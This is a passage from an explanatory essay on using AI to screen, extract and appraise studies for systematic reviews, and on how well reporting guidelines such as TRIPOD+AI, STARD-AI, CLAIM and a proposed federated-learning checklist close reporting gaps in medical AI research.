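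Accuracy is a poor measure of screening, as it is of diagnosing a rare disease, because so few records are relevant. In the ethics review, rejecting all 2,435 records would have been 98.4% accurate. Review teams need to know the share of relevant studies the model finds, but they can seldom measure it precisely. If a model finds all 30 relevant papers in a pilot, its true miss rate could still be about 10%. To show that the rate is no higher than about 2%, the model would have to find all the relevant papers in a pilot with about 150 of them, far more than most of these reviews include. Teams therefore have to rely on evaluations from similar reviews, as the position statement suggests.

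When AI extracts data for a review, the worst error is an invented value. Flemyng and colleagues list fabricated outputs among the risks of AI. A blank cell for the learning rate shows that the paper left it out, but a plausible invented value such as 0.001 hides the omission, and reviews of federated studies often need to count omissions. Asking the model to copy the sentence that supports each value makes these errors easier to catch, because a person can search the paper for that sentence.

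Risk-of-bias judgments are harder to automate because they often depend on what a paper doesn't mention. AI graders of free-text answers, which do a comparable job, are more reliable on some tasks than others, so a good result on one appraisal question is weak evidence about the next. It is also unclear whether AI help makes finished reviews better or worse. *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews* (Jay, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) is a study protocol published in May.

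### Human assessors disagree too

It would be unfair to hold language models to a standard that people don't meet. Assessors using PROBAST agreed well in one large review and poorly in others. Shea and colleagues had three pairs of raters apply AMSTAR 2 to 54 reviews. Of the 50 kappa values, 39 showed good agreement or better, seven showed moderate agreement and four were worse. The two raters who had helped develop the tool agreed no better than the other pairs.

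A model's agreement with one person is hard to interpret on its own. If two trained people agree on 80% of answers and a model agrees with each of them on 78%, the model is about as consistent as a third colleague would be. Reporting only the 78% makes the model look much worse. A fairer test compares the model and each person with a consensus that other experts reached without seeing the model's answers.

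People also make clerical errors that a few lines of code would catch without a language model. Three of the 23 quality totals in the histopathology review are wrong; one study's answers add up to 7, but the table has 9. The ethics review gives the number of full-text papers as both 268 and 302 in consecutive sentences, and only 268 fits its other counts.

When a model helps assess papers for a review, its errors can do more harm than a person's because they repeat. Two people will usually misread different papers, so comparing notes exposes many of their mistakes. A model that takes "validation set" to mean external validation may do so in every paper, and the review will then overstate how many studies tested their models elsewhere. Two people who start from the model's draft may not notice. It is safer for two people to assess each paper first and for the model to assess it separately,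 so that they can recheck the paper wherever the model disagrees.

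## Which reporting standards would close the gaps, and do they work?

Reviewers can't extract a learning rate or a patient-level split that a paper never reported. Reporting guidelines are meant to prevent these omissions by giving authors a checklist of what to state. Reviewers score the study itself with a separate appraisal tool, such as PROBAST+AI.

### Choosing a guideline by type of study

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main reporting guideline for prediction models, which estimate the probability that a patient has or will develop a condition. Its 27 items apply to any such model, from a regression equation to a neural network, and to teams that only test someone else's model. It replaces a 2015 version that mostly concerned regression. A companion guideline, TRIPOD-Cluster, covers data that come in clusters, such as patients from several hospitals.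 It is the closest existing guideline for federated studies, because a model can do well at one hospital and badly at another.

STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, which compare an AI test's answers with a reference standard. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025) present it as a minimum set of criteria in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It has 40 items, 14 of them new for AI and four revised from older ones, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that maps its plans onto the list. CLAIM is for medical imaging, and Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) updated it from 42 items to 44 in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*.

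A program that detects retinopathy in photographs could fall under TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI and CLAIM. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a 2026 guide for dental imaging researchers, warns that such resources serve different purposes and aren't interchangeable. A sensible rule is to pick the guideline that fits the paper's main claim (TRIPOD+AI for predicted risks, STARD-AI for yes-or-no answers) and add CLAIM's items on images and data splitting.

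Studies of language models have their own guidelines. TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Of these, 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the task and design. CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range, including foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many tasks. Its 44 items cover the model, the prompts, randomness in the answers, the test data, the grading and clinical use. Mese and colleagues expect authors to combine guidelines, so someone reporting a randomized trial of a language model would use CONSORT-AI for the trial and REFINE for the model.

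Unlike these standards, the STANDING Together recommendations concern the dataset instead of the study. They could be especially useful for public data, since one good description would serve every team that downloads the images.

### What the checklists require

The table compares three guidelines on nine details that reviewers need. The numbers refer to items in each guideline. "Required" means an item covers the detail, "partly" means an item covers some of it or mentions it only as an example, and "absent" means no item mentions it.

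| Detail | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI | CLAIM 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics with uncertainty | Required (12e, 23a) | Required (18, 31) | Required (28, 29, 37) |
| Calibration | Partly (12e) | Absent | Absent |
| Data source and access | Required (5a, 18e) | Required (11, 40a) | Required (7, 43) |
| How the data were split | Partly (12a) | Partly (15b) | Required (19, 20) |
| External validation | Required if done (16) | Required if done (15b, 29) | Required (33) |
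| Aggregation and training settings | Partly (12c, 12d) | Partly (15a, 15b) | Partly (22, 24–26) |
| Privacy method and parameters | Absent | Absent | Partly (11) |
| Code | Required (18f) | Required (40a) | Required (43) |
| Model version | Partly (22) | Partly (13) | Partly (23) |

All three guidelines require teams only to state whether their code is available, so a team can comply by writing that it is unavailable.

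CLAIM is clearly the best of the three on data splitting. Its Item 20 covers the level (patient, scan or image) at which the training and test sets are separate. The other two require a description of how the team divided the data, but "we held out 20% for testing" would arguably satisfy them without showing whether data leaked between the sets.

TRIPOD+AI has a similar loophole for calibration. Item 12e covers all the measures that the team used, with calibration as one of the examples, so a team that calculated only AUROC can comply by listing AUROC.

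None of the three mentions the aggregation rule. STARD-AI's item 15a covers the AI test "in sufficient detail to allow replication", which would in principle include aggregation, but such a general phrase only helps authors who already know which details matter. On privacy, CLAIM's item 11 covers de-identification, the removal of names and other identifying details from the data, but not what model updates might reveal.

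The "partly" entries for model version show why language models need separate guidelines. STARD-AI covers the version of the software that a team used to build its test, which isn't the same as a chatbot's version. TRIPOD-LLM covers the model's name and version, its training data cutoff date, and whether it stayed frozen during the study. Mese and colleagues point out that models with similar names can differ in how users access them, their safety layers and their quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory).

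Every round of federated training produces a new version of the shared model, but none of the 89 papers that Zhang and colleagues reviewed discussed version control.

### No consensus guideline for federated studies

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the checklist for federated methods that Zhang and colleagues called for in 2024. The EQUATOR Network is an international effort to improve the reporting of health research. In August 2026, the AI section of its *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs* listed projects on cluster analysis, mental health and foundation models for gut endoscopy, but none on federated learning. A group could be working on a checklist without having registered it there. A guide from the engineering association IEEE (2024) sets out principles and requirements for trustworthy federated machine learning systems, but it isn't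 a checklist for medical papers.

Developing a guideline can take years. Collins and colleagues registered TRIPOD+AI in May 2019 and published it in April 2024, after drafting 65 candidate items and surveying experts. The TRIPOD-LLM group used an expedited survey instead because language models were spreading quickly. A federated guideline could also use one, especially since much of the material it needs already exists.

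Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, propose the simplest standard so far, a six-level scale called FLASH that they modeled on the levels of driving automation:

- **Level 0:** one institution trains a model alone.
- **Level 1:** researchers divide one dataset among pretend sites.
- **Level 2:** researchers bring together data from several sites, then divide them again.
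- **Level 3:** separate institutions keep their own data and share only model updates, with a lot of manual setup.
- **Level 4:** the same, with standardized data and more automation.
- **Level 5:** training runs continuously inside live clinical systems, without human intervention.

Authors would state the level in one sentence of the abstract, so that readers could tell simulations from real networks, which they often can't do from a title. Li, Xu and colleagues found that 97 of the 107 federated studies they reviewed were simulations or prototypes, so most of the field would probably be at Level 1 or 2.

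Two authors proposed FLASH without a consensus process. It measures how real the network is, which is only one part of the quality of the evidence. The run between Britain and Thailand described earlier used synthetic X-rays but real sites, so it would probably count as Level 3. Matta and colleagues' simulation used nearly 700,000 photographs from real screening centers and would be Level 2, but it is far more informative for a doctor who wants to know how well a model detects disease.

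### A minimum list for federated studies

Li, Xiang and colleagues end their review of heart-disease studies with a "minimum reporting checklist" based on the gaps they found. It lists about 70 details in eight groups, including the learning rate, bandwidth assumptions and the criteria for withdrawing a bad update. A hospital about to install a federated system may want all of them, but most readers need far fewer to interpret a published result.

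The shorter list below keeps the details needed to interpret the result, and the last column fills them in for a real federated learning study. In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025) trained models to find landmarks and calcium deposits on heart CT scans, which doctors use to plan valve replacements.

| Item | Why a reader needs it | Recommended by | Entry for the heart-scan study |
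|---|---|---|---|
| Real or simulated sites | A simulation doesn't test connections or agreements between hospitals | Santos and Keane | Real, at least FLASH Level 3 |
| Who the sites were | Hospitals differ in patients, scanners and labels | Li, Xiang and colleagues | Eight cardiology and radiology departments at German university hospitals; only some of the data had labels |
| What left each site, and who received it | This determines what could leak | Li, Xiang and colleagues | Model weights, which went to a server at Heidelberg University |
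| Aggregation rule | Different rules produce different models | Li, Xiang and colleagues | A "popular variant" of FedAvg, with a citation |
| Local epochs, rounds and stopping rule | A model's score can depend on which round the team publishes | Zhang and colleagues | 10 local epochs in each of 20 rounds, for every model |
| Protection, and against whom | "Secure" can refer to outsiders, the server or neither | Li, Xiang and colleagues | Encrypted connection, passwords and a list of permitted internet addresses, all against outsiders |
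| What the federated model was compared with | A hospital needs to know whether joining is worthwhile | Li, Xiang and colleagues | Locally trained models and other federated versions |
| Testing at hospitals that took no part in training | Participating hospitals have already shaped the model | Li, Xiang and colleagues | Yes, at held-out sites |

Nearly every entry fits on one line. The weakest entry is the aggregation rule, because readers have to look up another paper to learn which variant the team used. Naming the variant would take one or two words.

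Four more items consist of numbers or links, which fit better in a table or at the end of a paper:

- **Patients and positive cases at each site.** These usually determine the weights in FedAvg and the strength of any privacy guarantee. Li, Xiang and colleagues ask for both.
- **Local training settings.** They also ask for the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and method of tuning. The starting values of the model, which papers often leave out, belong here too.
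- **Results at each site, with uncertainty and calibration.** In the Dutch heart-valve study, the federated model's calibration varied between external hospitals. Only two of the 22 heart-disease studies clearly reported calibration.
- **Links to code and the trained model, and ε and δ if the team used differential privacy.** Zhang and colleagues recommend releasing code and models, and Li, Xiang and colleagues recommend stating the privacy budget.

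The heart-scan study also shows why it matters to report the number of test scans. Li, Xiang and colleagues list an average Dice score of 0.692 for one federated model and 0.644 for a locally trained one, with standard deviations that appear to be 0.23 and 0.29. If the two results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −0.02 to 0.12 with 100 test scans and about 0.02 to 0.07 with 1,000. The same two averages could therefore be weak or fairly good evidence for federation, depending on the number of test scans.

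Li, Xiang and colleagues want authors to publish the number of patients at each site, but Zhang and colleagues warn that this number can be sensitive. Publishing it is probably harmless for a common disease at a large hospital. For a rare disease at a small hospital, a range such as "10 to 20 patients" would give a reviewer most of what they need.

### Do guidelines change what authors report?

The evidence that reporting guidelines work is mostly encouraging but weak. Klement and El Emam (2023), in *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Modeling Studies*, cite several studies in which papers that used a guideline reported their methods more completely, and others linking better adherence to favorable editorial decisions, more citations and publication in higher-impact journals. An evaluation of how peer reviewers use guidelines was inconclusive.

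Associations like these can't separate the effect of a checklist from the care of the people who use it. A team that fills in a 27-item checklist would probably have described its missing data anyway. A high-impact journal may also have more staff to ask authors for missing details, whether or not it endorses a guideline.

Comparing adherence over time also gives only weak evidence that reporting standards work. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* scored 138 brain tumor papers from 2018 to 2021, a period that includes the release of the first version of CLAIM in March 2020. The average was 20 of 42 items, or 48%. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a 2026 review of AI that looks for disease around dental implants, found an average compliance of 73.3%. The higher score may not reflect better reporting,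 because the two reviews cover different diseases and their assessors may have differed in strictness. A convincing comparison would have the same assessors score papers from one field before and after a guideline appeared, with journals that didn't adopt it as a control.

It is also too early to judge the newest guidelines. STARD-AI came out in the autumn of 2025, so few of the papers in current reviews could have used it. Some researchers don't seem to have noticed it yet. *Diagnostic accuracy of ovarian cancer using convolutional neural network*, a 2026 meta-analysis, still describes it as in preparation.

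The share of radiology language-model studies that printed their full prompts was already falling in 2024, when the language-model guidelines were only beginning to appear. If that share rises in the next few years, the guidelines may be part of the reason. Even if it stays flat, they might have stopped a decline, but nobody could tell without a comparison group.

Santos and Keane note that most major journals now require guidelines that began as voluntary. But requiring a checklist doesn't ensure that authors fill it in accurately. Kocak, Keles and Akinci D'Antonoli looked at papers that cited CLAIM as a standard they had followed. According to the European Society of Radiology's summary, *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging*, 70 of the papers (59%) only mentioned some kind of adherence and gave no proof.

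Even completed checklists often contained incorrect claims. When the researchers checked the claims item by item, an average of 81% were correct, ranging from 57% to 93% depending on the item. At that average, a team that ticked all 42 items of the original CLAIM would have ticked about eight incorrectly. An editor without time to check all 42 could check the few that authors most often get wrong.

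### Objections to checklists

Researchers complain, with some reason, that there are too many guidelines. Klement and El Emam screened 192 articles, assessed 27 guidelines for machine-learning studies and rated 17 as high quality. None of the 17 covered all 37 items that the pair drew from them. The median guideline included 75% of the items on describing data but only 33% of those on explainability, meaning ways to show why a model made a prediction. Klement and El Emam proposed a consolidated checklist, which helps authors who choose it but also adds to the number of guidelines.

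Checklists also tend to grow. REFINE started with 39 items, and its 54 panelists could vote to keep or remove each one. Every item reached the 75% needed to keep it, as did all nine new proposals, so the list grew to 44 even after some merging. This is probably because each item looks reasonable alone and panelists don't have to fill in the checklist when they vote. REFINE's developers didn't pilot the final checklist with outside users, and Klement and El Emam found pilot testing for fewer than half of the guidelines they assessed.

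*MAIC–10 brief quality checklist for publications using artificial intelligence and medical images* condensed six longer checklists into one. TRIPOD-LLM instead lets authors skip modules that don't apply to them. For federated learning, adding about a dozen items to TRIPOD+AI or CLAIM seems better than writing a complete new guideline, which would make authors describe their patients and outcomes twice.

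Getting authors to complete the checklists properly is harder. TRIPOD+AI's item 18c requires authors to say where readers can find the protocol or to state that they didn't prepare one. One team's completed *TRIPOD+AI Checklist* has "Not applicable" for this item, which does neither. The team probably had no protocol, but readers have to guess. Another team submitted *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* with nine of its 48 rows blank, including those for sample size, registration, protocol, funding, and data and code. Leaving the adverse events row blank may be reasonable for that study, but the checklist is meant to prevent the other omissions.

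Some claims of adherence can't be literally true. *A Deep Learning Model for Preoperative Differentiation of Glioblastoma* reports that its team selected and followed the STARD-AI guidelines after visiting the EQUATOR website in January 2022, more than three years before the finished guideline appeared. A protocol for developing it, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, was public by January 2022, so the team may have worked from that or from the older STARD. Citing either under its own name would have been fine.

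Reporting guidelines leave companies room to protect trade secrets, which companies sometimes say full reporting would reveal. STARD-AI's item 40a allows restrictions on data and code as long as researchers describe them, and TRIPOD+AI's item 18f covers only whether the code is available. A company can keep its network design secret and still report how many patients it tested, where they came from, whether any of them were also in the training data, and how many the model got wrong. None of that would help a competitor copy the product, so protecting its engineering doesn't justify withholding test results.

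Page limits are a poor reason to leave out training settings. *OsteoNet-X*, which detects osteoporosis on knee X-rays, describes its simulated federation in fewer than 200 words, including the number of sites (five), the optimizer (AdamW), the batch size (16), the local epochs (3), the rounds (20) and the formula for the weights. Authors can put longer details in a supplement, which has no page limit at most journals.

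Where a paper reports a detail can matter as much as whether it reports it at all. *Privacy-Preserving Hybrid GA–LSTM Ensemble for Typhoid Detection Using Optimised Clinical Feature Selection* has a clear paragraph on its limitations, where the researchers state that they simulated the sites from a single dataset and that FedAvg gives no formal protection against attacks that reconstruct patient data. But the title begins with "Privacy-Preserving", and many more people will read the title than the limitations. This is the best argument for Santos and Keane's idea of putting the FLASH level in the abstract.

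The most serious objection to reporting standards is that a fully reported study can still be biased. The sentence "we split the data by image" satisfies CLAIM's item 20, even though it describes a data leak. The dental-implant studies averaged 73.3% compliance, but none had external validation, a registration or an accessible protocol. The ovarian-cancer meta-analysis suggests adding a scoring system to CLAIM to measure risk of bias. That seems like a mistake, because a single score would let 40 satisfied items outweigh one fatal flaw, and reviewers already have PROBAST+AI and QUADAS-3 for judging flaws. Reporting guidelines help by getting studies to include the information those tools require, so that reviewers can answer the leakage question "yes" or "no" instead of "no information".

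### Code, test servers and registration

Checklists depend on authors knowing what they did and describing it accurately. Three other remedies depend on this less, and each of them catches different problems:

| Problem | Checklist | Shared code | Test server | Registered protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same patients in training and test data | Reveals it if authors state how they split the data | Usually reveals it | Prevents it if the test patients aren't public elsewhere | Rarely helps |
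| Best round or threshold chosen on test data | Reveals it if authors admit it | Often reveals it | Limits it by restricting submissions | Discourages it |
| Missing training settings | Supplies them | Supplies them | No help | Supplies only the planned ones |
| Test patients unlike those at the reader's hospital | Reveals it | No help | No help | Sometimes reveals it |

Shared code is the best remedy for missing settings, because the program can't run without a learning rate or an aggregation rule. It also records what the team did, including steps they forgot or didn't think worth mentioning. But undocumented scripts may be nearly useless to anyone else, so it makes sense that Pollard, Sounack and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*, plan a checklist for the code that accompanies prediction models.

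If a federated study releases its code, outsiders can confirm the aggregation rule and test the method on public data. They can't check the published score, because they can't run the code on records that never left the hospitals.

A test server removes the need to trust researchers' own testing. Organizers keep a set of patients whose diagnoses they don't publish. Teams submit their models or predictions, and the server calculates the same metrics for everybody. Teams therefore can't tune a threshold on the answers, and their results are directly comparable, which is rare among published papers.

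Test servers are vulnerable to repeated submission. Suppose 20 equally good models each have a true accuracy of 85%, and the server tests them on 500 images. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 88% by luck. Organizers can limit the number of submissions or keep a second test set for a final round. The server also tests models only on the patients in its own dataset, so a top score doesn't guarantee that a model will work in a clinic with different cameras.

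Federated networks could build a version of this with little extra effort. One hospital stays out of training, receives the finished model, runs it on its own patients and returns the raw counts for each threshold. No patient records leave the hospital, and the developers never see the test data. Li, Xu and colleagues found a held-out group of patients for evaluation in only 12 of 107 studies.

Registering a protocol means publishing the study plan, including the main metric, the threshold and the stopping rule, before seeing the results. Drug trials have long worked this way. Registration is less reliable for AI studies that use existing data, because a team could explore the records first and then register whatever worked best, and readers couldn't tell from the registration date.

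Real federations are better placed to register their plans than most AI studies. Santos and Keane point out that federations usually need formal agreements between the institutions before training starts, even though the raw data stay where they are. The hospitals therefore have to agree on much of the plan in writing anyway. Publishing that plan, with the number of rounds and how the team will choose the final model, would take little extra work and answer the question that reviewers of these studies most often have to ask their authors.
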